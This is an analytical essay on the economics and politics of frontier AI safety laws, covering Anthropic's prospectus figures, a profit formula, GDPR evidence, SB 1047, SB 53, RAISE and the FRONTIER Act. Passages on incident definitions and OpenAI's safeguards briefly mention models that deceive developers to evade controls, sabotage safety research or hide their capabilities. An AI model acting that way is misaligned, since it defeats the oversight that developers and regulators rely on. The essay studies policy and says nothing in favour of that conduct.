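# Which AI safety requirements can pass: rules that leave revenue intact and rules that cap it

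## How a safety requirement changes an AI company's income

AI safety requirements are rules meant to keep the most capable AI systems from causing severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or acting outside human control. Some are laws, and others are voluntary commitments by companies, often made with a government looking on. They fall mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of these companies in the United States at five to ten. Lawmakers have several ways to decide which developers to cover. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing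 to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer criteria based on the company, such as its annual spending on research or on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models.

A compliance-only safety requirement, such as a duty to publish a safety plan, adds a cost but doesn't limit a company's sales. A volume-limiting requirement restricts how much the company may sell, to whom, or for what use. A pacing requirement slows the development of more capable models but doesn't restrict sales of existing ones.

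Whether a safety requirement caps a company's revenue affects whether it can become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine American and international frameworks up to June 2026. The heaviest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. That fits the idea that companies block what costs them money, but "heavy" covers paperwork, lawsuits, outside inspectors and orders to shut a model down, which affect a company's finances very differently. Telling them apart requires knowing how a frontier developer makes its money.

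### Earning and spending

AI companies earn money in three main ways. Individuals pay a monthly subscription to use the models up to some limit. Software developers pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, with separate prices for the text they send in and the text the model produces. Larger businesses sign contracts, which usually also charge by use but may give a discount for committing to a minimum spend.

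Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best documented case because in October 2026 it filed an S-1, the prospectus US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported first-half revenue of $16.28 billion, of which about $13.1 billion, or 80%, came from business customers who pay for what they use. Most of the company's income therefore depends on how much these customers use, and they can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

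Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

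Kahn put the cost of answering customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of the year, which is roughly 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The whole computing bill is much larger because it also includes research on new models. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. Total operating expenses came to $17.5 billion, including about $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation programme, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's position in 2025 was much worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of $13.07 billion in revenue against $34 billion in costs, nearly half of which went to Microsoft.

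A developer also has to buy its computing power years ahead. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). As of June, its customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments, the company told investors. Prospectuses routinely list possible risks, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so this warning doesn't mean the company is in distress. But because much of the computing bill is due however little the company sells, a frontier developer would fear a limit on sales more than a new compliance cost.

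### Scarce capacity already limits sales

Nearly all of this revenue comes from inference, the running of a trained model to answer users. Each answer takes time on specialised chips. Bigger models need more computing power in everyday use as well as in training, which people long overlooked, as the compute researcher Lennart Heim explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A developer without enough chips has to turn customers away or limit their use, even if the law allows it to serve them.

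Demand for AI computing appears to be growing faster than supply. The most careful estimate of supply comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the world's capacity to serve AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year. The paper models how fast Nvidia's recent chips could serve one large open model, then corrects the result against 111 real test runs. Rough indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, have been growing about tenfold a year.

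The levels of supply and demand are less alarming than their growth rates. Those chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model must read before each answer. If all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but they would struggle with long coding sessions, in which the model rereads a large amount of text. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, and they cover only about 40% of the world's AI chips by computing power.

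The evidence from individual companies is firmer. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours in the spring. In the third quarter it bought compute under short-term contracts that it said "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term supply, and Sacra puts the amount at $5 billion. A company with idle chips would not pay that premium. The shortage was industry-wide in April, when Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year by the largest cloud companies was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Supply has since grown quickly. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the May estimate but still well short of tenfold.

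However, Anthropic gave up about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters through price cuts on new models and contractual discounts. Sellers do not normally cut prices in a severe shortage. Most likely, customers could switch to rivals, so each developer was short of chips but still could not charge whatever it liked.

The shortage of computing capacity changes how much some safety rules cost a company. If it can already sell everything its chips produce, a ban on one group of customers may cost it little, because others are waiting for the capacity. A limit on total sales that is higher than the company can serve costs it nothing until new data centres raise its capacity above the limit. A safeguard that runs on the same chips costs more than its electricity, because it uses capacity the company could otherwise sell.

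### A formula for the profit from one model

One line of arithmetic holds most of what follows:

profit from a model = (p − c − s − l) × q × (T − d) − F

The symbols stand for these quantities:

- p is the price of one unit, say a million tokens.
- c is the running cost of producing that unit, mainly chips and electricity.
- s is the cost of safeguards on that unit, such as a second model that checks each request for signs of misuse.
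- l is the expected liability on that unit: what the company can expect to pay in damages and penalties, averaged over everything it sells.
- q is the number of units it sells in a day.
- T is the number of days between the planned release and the day a newer model replaces this one.
- d is the number of days by which a requirement delays the release.
- F is the fixed cost of compliance, which stays the same however much the company sells.

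The formula multiplies the margin per unit (the bracket on the left) by daily volume and days on sale, then subtracts the fixed cost. It leaves out the cost of training the model because the company has already paid it by the time sales begin.

F does not grow with sales, so a company that doubles its sales halves F per unit. The company pays the safeguard and liability costs, s and l, on every unit it sells. Lawyers might call both kinds "compliance costs", but they affect a company that sells at Anthropic's scale differently.

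A model's main selling period, T, is short in this industry. Azhar (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that over 80% of the company's current revenue came from models six months old or less. If T is 180 days, a 60-day delay removes a third of it. The company loses less than a third of the revenue, because customers keep paying for the older model during the delay. The loss also depends on whether competitors are delayed. If a rule delays every developer by 60 days, the rival model that would have replaced this one also arrives 60 days later, so T grows by about the length of the delay, d. If only one company is delayed, its customers have a reason to switch to a competitor.

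The formula covers only one model, but a developer's investors are mostly paying for models that do not exist yet. The value of those future models needs a separate term, V, added to the profits from current models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems with little human work. By that interpretation, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Pacing requirements affect V but not p or q, and they may even lengthen T, since a model stays on sale longer when its successor comes later.

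The formula makes two simplifications. It holds the price fixed, whereas a limit on the whole industry's output would probably push prices up, which is why a cap can sometimes raise profits. It also assumes that companies want only money. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in its case the responsible development of AI (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Only evidence can show how much weight that duty carries when it costs a billion dollars. The formula gives a first guess at each company's reaction, and the real reaction may differ.

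### Seven kinds of requirement

Nearly every proposal for frontier AI acts on one or two of these symbols, and that gives seven kinds.

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish its safety plan or report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, are mainly disclosure rules. Complying with them takes staff and lawyers, so the cost is part of F.

Audits bring in an outside evaluator to test the model or to check that the company follows its plan. This is also F, and a larger one. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and RAISE before the bills became law, though CSIS notes that Illinois kept it as a binding requirement in SB 315. The fee alone hardly explains this resistance to audits.

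Requiring approval before release delays a launch until a government permits it, and mainly affects d. The White House considered something close to this in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The June executive order called only for voluntary early access.

Safety requirements can raise per-use costs through s, the cost of safeguards that run on every request, or through l, the cost of liability. SB 1047 would have raised l by setting a duty of reasonable care and letting California's attorney general seek damages for mass casualties or for harm above $500 million. But l is a poor measure of this kind of risk, because liability looks tiny when averaged over billions of requests, while a company's board worries about a single case that could bankrupt it.

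Bans on particular customers or uses remove part of q. On June 12, 2026, the US government used its export control powers to order that non-US citizens have no access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Caps on output limit q, the quantity sold, for everyone. No state bill in the CSIS comparison caps how much a developer may sell in a year. The closest provision was the "kill switch" in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely if it passed certain risk thresholds. A shutdown would have reduced q to zero in an emergency. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omit this requirement.

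Pacing requirements affect V by slowing work on the next generation of models. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators into its offices without waiting for other companies, but would slow its research only if the rest of the industry slowed down too. We would expect this difference from the formula, because evaluators add to F, while a slowdown by one company shifts V to its competitors.

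The table sets out what each kind changes and how a developer that cared only about profit would react.

| Kind of requirement | Term it changes | Reaction to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | F, slightly | Acceptance or support from large developers; complaints from small ones, for whom the same bill weighs more |
| Audits | F; also d if the launch has to wait | Acceptance if the company can choose the auditor and the timing; opposition if the auditor can hold up a release |
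| Approval before release | d | Opposition, strongest from the company with a new model ready; milder if rivals wait equally long |
| Per-use costs | s or l | Opposition that grows with sales, and attempts to pass the cost on in p |
| Bans on customers or uses | q, for one group | Opposition in proportion to what the group spends; little while other buyers are queueing for the capacity |
| Caps on output | q, for everyone; p may rise | Opposition from developers that are growing fast; possible support from established ones if higher prices make up for lost volume |
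| Pacing requirements | V; T may lengthen | Refusal to act alone; possible support for a rule that binds every serious rival |

### A worked comparison

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Suppose that quarter is typical, prices stay fixed, and the company runs a compliance programme that costs $100 million a year. The $100 million is invented for illustration, and it is high for a law that mainly requires documents.

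A programme of that size costs $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue. A rule that cut sales volume by 10% at fixed prices would reduce revenue by $1.7 billion each quarter, 68 times as much. The company would also spend less on serving customers. If that still costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the first half, the company would save about $250 million, and profit would fall by about $1.45 billion. The saving is doubtful if the company must pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, although it could use the idle chips for research.

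The actual operating loss for the quarter was $567 million. The compliance programme would have raised it to $592 million, and the 10% cut in volume would have raised it to about $2 billion. The programme would have to cost some $5.8 billion a year to reduce operating income as much as the cut.

The other kinds fall between these two. A safeguard that costs 1% of the price of each unit comes to $170 million a quarter, nearly seven times the cost of the whole compliance programme. If a new model would have raised the company's daily revenue by 10%, each day of delay costs about $18 million in lost sales, and a thirty-day delay costs about $550 million per release. The 10% is the weak point of this estimate. Revenue rose by 47% over the quarter, but the accounts do not show how much of that came from better models and how much from a growing market.

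A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. The same $100 million programme would have taken 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue a year earlier, when it earned $1.4 billion a quarter. That share fell to a twelfth in twelve months without any change in the rule. A developer with $100 million in yearly sales could not bear the cost. This is why laws in this field usually exempt small firms, and why large firms may not mind a fixed cost that their smaller rivals have to pay.

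Fixed prices are the least realistic of these assumptions. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters cost it 24 times what the hypothetical compliance programme would have cost over the same three months. Competition affects Anthropic's income more than any disclosure law could, and a rule that weakened competition could raise that income.

These numbers don't measure safety, because the formula has no term for the harm a rule prevents. A rule that costs a company little can prevent a great deal of harm if it reveals a dangerous flaw in time, or it can prevent none. The cost to the company helps predict who will lobby against a bill, but the benefit to everyone else needs separate evidence.

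### The label on a bill does not settle its class

Legislators name their bills after what they want to achieve, so requirements with the same name can affect income very differently, and audits are the clearest example. An auditor who visits once a year and writes a report adds to F. If the law forbids release until the auditor has finished, the audit can also delay the release, by an amount that depends on what the company would have been doing anyway. If the audit takes 45 days and the company would have spent 30 of them on its own final tests, with the auditor working alongside, the release slips by 15 days. On the assumptions above, that delay costs about $280 million, while the auditor's fee might be a few million. A company that opposes such a clause is objecting to the 15 days, so a legislator who wants the audit to pass could offer to let the auditor start earlier. These figures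 don't show whether an audit that cannot hold up a launch still reduces risk.

Rules on the use of AI, by contrast, can cost developers more than they appear to. They put the legal duty on the hospital or bank that uses a model, so the developer pays nothing directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such rules still burden developers, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting the technology, which lowers q in the formula. A use rule may thus limit AI companies' volume more than a rule that regulates them directly, though the loss is harder to see because it is spread over many customers.

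Whether a safeguard caps revenue can depend on the supply of chips. When a developer has spare capacity, a program that screens each request adds a little to s. During a shortage, the program uses chips that could have served paying customers. If it uses 5% of the company's inference capacity, the company can sell about 5% less, which is about $850 million a quarter at Anthropic's scale. The screening requirement then limits revenue, even though it isn't written as a cap, until enough new data centres open.

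Even a disclosure rule can become more demanding, because a court may hold a company to the safety plan it has published, and plaintiffs' lawyers will try to make that happen. The duty to publish adds more to l when the plan is more precise, which gives the company a reason to keep it vague.

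## Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents

Disclosure has been the easiest AI safety requirement to pass. California and New York enacted disclosure laws in 2025, and the European Union has a stricter version. These laws require a company to publish its plan for managing severe risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the government. The cost is mostly fixed, so it will be negligible for a developer of Anthropic's size, which might even benefit if the same work is a heavier burden for smaller competitors.

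### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a large firm may do better by raising its competitors' costs than by cutting its own prices. A large firm that cuts prices to beat its competitors has to lose money first, and it loses more than they do because it sells more at the low price. Raising their costs avoids this loss. Rivals with higher costs immediately produce less, so the large firm can raise its price or take more of the market even if no rival goes bankrupt. One of the paper's examples is mandatory product standards, which may shut out rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

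In their model one dominant firm sets the price. Its small competitors accept that price and produce until the next unit would cost more than it earns. The dominant firm profits from a cost-raising rule if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s)

ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost. σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by ε percent and the small firms increase their output by ε_s percent.

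Suppose a large firm sells 80 units and a small one sells 20, at $10 each. For each $1 increase in price, customers buy 5 fewer units and the small firm offers 5 more, so the right-hand side of the condition is 2. A rule then costs each firm about $20, which is 25 cents a unit for the large firm and $1 a unit for the small one. The small firm's cost per unit is 4 times the large firm's, which is more than 2, so the large firm should gain. At $10, the small firm now offers only 15 units, so demand exceeds supply and the price rises to $10.50. Customers then buy 97.5 units, 17.5 of them from the small firm. The large firm earns an extra 50 cents on each of its 80 units, or $40, and pays $20 for compliance, so its profit rises by $20. The small firm's profit falls, and customers pay 5% more.

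This example assumes that the small firm's burden grows with its sales. A fixed cost, such as a lawyer's yearly fee, doesn't change the cost of the next unit. If each firm had a fixed cost of $20, the small firm would go on selling 20 units, the price would stay at $10, and both firms would be $20 poorer. A fixed cost helps the large firm only if it drives a competitor out or keeps a new one from entering. *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows when this is profitable. In most standard models of competition between a few firms, losing one competitor adds more to each remaining firm's profit when there are fewer firms to begin with. Under that condition, a firm can gain by raising everyone's fixed costs, even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more. If the small firm in the example had been making a profit of $15, a $20 fixed cost would push it out. The price would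 have to rise to $14 for demand to fall to the large firm's 80 units, which would bring the large firm $320 in extra revenue after paying $20 in fixed costs.

The AI laws of 2025 mostly block this route. California's SB 53 reserves its full set of duties for developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so the start-ups that a large company might want to burden are exempt from the full set. Under the theory, the biggest developers therefore gain little from the law, though it also costs them little.

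### What happened to market concentration after GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a good test of the theory because it applied to both large and small companies. Since May 25, 2018, it has restricted how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers. The sites tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of the year,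 the number of suppliers and their concentration had returned to earlier levels, except that concentration among advertising suppliers was still 6.3% higher.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed over 110,000 websites for a year before the law and six months after it. Google's overall market share rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%, but the market shrank, and the number of sites using Google's services fell by about 2.5%. Google's share rose by 1.4 points in visitor statistics, from 39%, but fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players. The researchers are cautious about attributing these changes to the law because it took effect across the EU at once and even websites outside its reach changed their behaviour.

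Frey and Presidente estimated in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) that GDPR cut the profits of firms operating in the EU by 8% on average but their sales by only 2%, so most of the lost profit came from higher costs. Tech Monitor, reporting on the same research, said that large IT companies lost 4.6% of their profits and small ones about 12%.

Yun (2024) reviewed 31 studies in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* and concluded that GDPR had modestly improved data protection but reduced start-up activity and increased market concentration. However, Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that GDPR made the social media market less concentrated up to 2020, with a stronger effect on large companies, and that the effect then faded.

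Large firms thus only lost less than small ones, whereas the theory claims they can gain. Customers also seem to have started the shift towards big suppliers. Under GDPR a website can be liable for a supplier's privacy violations, and Peukert and colleagues suggest that websites chose large suppliers as the safer option. SB 53 puts no such liability on an AI developer's customers, so the shift should be weaker under that law, though a cautious hospital might still prefer a developer with a published safety plan.

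Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. The rebound in late 2018 happened while nobody was enforcing GDPR, so it is weak evidence of what strict enforcement of AI rules would do.

The nearest measured figures for compliance costs also come from GDPR. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* cites surveys that put the typical bill at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies and $70 million for large ones. Decarolis and Firullo's evidence review in *Unlocking growth* finds that such spending recurs every year. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, $70 million is about 0.1% of yearly revenue. It would be 14% for a developer that only just reaches SB 53's threshold, although such a company would probably spend closer to $1.7 million. As an estimate for SB 53, $70 million is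 more likely too high than too low, because GDPR covers every use of personal data in a business, while SB 53 covers a few documents and reports about the most capable models.

### Two California bills, clause by clause

State senator Scott Wiener introduced both of California's frontier AI bills, which went to Governor Gavin Newsom one year apart. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains the full text of the first. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes the second bill's definition of harm and its penalties, and The National Law Review gives its deadlines.

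| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing; companies that retrain such models at large scale; operators of big computing clusters; auditors | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the full duties only for those earning at least $500 million a year |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
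| Safety plan | Publish and follow it; outsiders must be able to tell whether the company did | Publish and follow it; review it yearly; update it within 30 days of a material change |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down before training begins | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Optional, but the developer discloses whether it used one |
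| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for later violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

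The two bills have similar safety plan requirements, which supporters of SB 1047 thought were most of what it did. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, described the main requirement as choosing a set of safety protocols, publishing them and abiding by them. On paper that is close to SB 53. But a company's finance department would have been more concerned about SB 1047's other provisions. Its ban on release when the risk is "unreasonable" could stop a new model from earning anything, and the developer wouldn't know exactly what counted as unreasonable until a court decided. Its percentage penalties applied when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They grew with the cost of training, and for the cheapest model under the bill they came to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight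 minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in what counts as an incident as well as in their reporting deadlines. SB 1047 defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including theft of a model and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) lists what counts under SB 53, and most of it involves harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls outside testing, if this significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. A state agency would have learned of more near misses under the vetoed bill. SB 53 does add one source of early information that SB 1047 lacked. According to The National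 Law Review, large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

### Where the companies stood

Companies' positions varied more than their finances alone would predict. The table combines their own letters and statements with a company-by-company record from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The last column covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act.

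| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", then cautiously favourable | Endorsed it | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to defer to federal and international rules | Signed |
| Google | "Oppose unless amended" | Its trade group TechNet opposed it | Signed |
| Meta | Lobbied against it | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature | Refused |
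| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported it | No public position | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

Anthropic helped rewrite SB 1047, then told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. A year later it endorsed SB 53 without that hesitation, calling it a "trust-but-verify" approach. OpenAI had objected to SB 1047's outside evaluation and incident reporting, arguing that they would put American firms at a disadvantage. Its letter on SB 53 argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation without improving safety. Some observers read the letter as opposition, but the Future of Life Institute recorded no public stance from OpenAI. OpenAI got part of what it wanted, because SB 53 lets a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by declaring that it will follow a designated federal standard (Morrison Foerster, *California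 enacts AI safety transparency regulation*, 2025).

Opposition to SB 53 was milder than opposition to SB 1047 and came mostly through trade groups, roughly as one would expect for a bill that imposes a small fixed cost. TechNet said the bill's scope was too broad and that disclosure could expose trade secrets and make security weaknesses worse. These objections were not mainly about money, and a compliance budget doesn't include the harm from giving competitors and attackers information in a published plan.

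Either self-interest or concern about safety could explain Musk's support for the heavier bill. xAI had less revenue to lose in 2024 than its rivals, and a rule that slowed the leaders could have helped it, but Musk had also warned about dangerous AI for years.

### The same narrowing in New York, and a heavier code in Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025. Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised it. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, it had lost several provisions from earlier versions. According to CSIS, these included an obligation to withhold high-risk models, mandatory outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, and coverage of cheaper models trained on a larger model's answers. The signed act also replaced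 a training-cost threshold with SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million.

Legislators also made parts of RAISE stricter by lowering the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50 and adding loss of control to the list of risks. RAISE kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

Europe asked for more, and most companies still agreed. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and secure them against attack. Most of the details are in the code of practice, which requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. When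 companies complained during the drafting that outside evaluation went beyond the act, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group writing that part of the code, answered that they should not "grade their own homework".

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had lobbied to weaken the AI Act, yet all of them except Meta signed the code, as did Anthropic and Amazon. The act had already set their main duties, and signing gave them a ready-made way to show that they complied, whereas a company that refuses has to find its own. Their decision to sign therefore doesn't show that they would have accepted the code's terms if they could have stopped the act.

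### Why the second California bill became law

SB 53 was cheaper than SB 1047, applied to fewer parties, and followed an expert report that Newsom had asked for. Any of these could explain why he signed it.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used and was not based on empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He warned against curbing innovation but did not mention the cost of compliance.

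The size threshold seems not to have been the real obstacle to the first bill, because Newsom signed a second one, SB 53, that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 also added the revenue floor, so it covers only the largest companies, even though Newsom had criticised that narrow coverage. CSIS notes that an earlier draft came closer to meeting his objection. It told the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, so that lawmakers could decide whether to cover them. Legislators dropped that clause before he signed the bill.

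SB 53's narrower scope probably also helped by reducing the number of opponents. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities and be ready to shut down their machines. SB 53 has no requirements for these companies.

The expert report had a clearer effect. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that, on the day of the veto, Newsom announced he was working with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others on an evidence-based analysis of frontier models. The group published its report in June 2025, and the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 presents the bill as following from the veto and the group's work. The report met Newsom's demand for evidence and let him sign a frontier AI bill without contradicting his veto.

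The report's support does not explain which clauses survived, though, because it backed transparency, whistleblower protection and evaluation by outsiders alike. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation, the most intrusive of the three, to SB 53 in July, a month after the report came out, but removed it before the final vote. Industry opposition more likely explains the removal, because the same measure was dropped from New York's bill after fierce resistance.

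Cost is the best single explanation of what the final laws contain, if it includes delayed or lost sales as well as compliance budgets. But it doesn't explain why New York removed whistleblower protection, which researchers consider both cheap and effective. New York passed its law without commissioning a report like California's, and moved towards SB 53's wording once it was written. California's report may have mattered most to the first governor to sign. Two California bills are too few to separate these influences with much confidence.

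### The first test of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety plan. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards that the plan required at that level. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

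*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. It also called the wording of its plan "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the plan didn't look ambiguous to him. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode as one of the bill's three sponsors, so Calvin had an interest in seeing it work. The attorney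 general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute was about what the plan meant, and OpenAI, which had written the plan, could use its unclear wording as a defence. SB 1047 tried to prevent this by requiring plans to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had met them. That clause would have added little to the cost of compliance, but it would have made a broken promise much easier to prove, which would cost a developer more.

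Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the alleged breach was embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". He said the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it at any time, as long as the company is honest about the plan and follows it. CSIS is similarly critical of the frameworks as a group, because they mirror company practices that were not impressive. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, gave its top-rated company 34%.

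Writing existing practice into law changes companies' obligations even when the practice stays the same. A company can drop a voluntary promise without telling anyone, but under SB 53 it has to publish the change. The law firm ZwillGen warned its clients that misleading statements about safety may now bring civil liability, and that their existing documents might need an overhaul to be specific enough. That advice suggests that the law required more than some companies had been doing. The law also holds the least careful large developer to a minimum that more careful ones had adopted by choice, which may be why Anthropic was comfortable endorsing it.

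A disclosure law cannot make a developer hold back a dangerous model. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of vetted organisations in April 2026, no authority could have ordered it to do so. SB 53 would have required another developer in the same position to publish its reasoning and follow its own safety plan, but the developer could legally have released the model if its plan allowed it.

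Whistleblower protection may do more than the published documents, because employees, unlike the public, can see whether the company follows its plan. Employees can now report to the attorney general, and the law prohibits developers from retaliating. An employee who sues and wins can get only a court order and legal fees, not damages.

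## Audits and outside evaluators

The public cannot see whether a company follows the safety plan it has published. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares this to requiring Walmart to report its income in a world without auditors. Walmart could obey the law by publishing a number, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it was right.

In an AI safety audit, an outsider examines a company's records, staff and models and reports on them. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass easily. An adequacy assessment checks whether the plan is good enough.

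### How the FRONTIER Act's audits would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9925, would require both kinds of audit. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four colleagues from both parties. Like SB 53, it applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Only two groups of these companies would need audits, defined by their revenue and by their spending on AI development over the previous three years.

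| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What outsiders examine | Whether the company followed its own safety plan | The same, and whether its plan, governance and safeguards are adequate |
| Who does the work | Any competent third party | A third party for compliance; a verifier with a federal licence for adequacy |
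| How often | Every year | Every year for compliance; at least every six months for adequacy |

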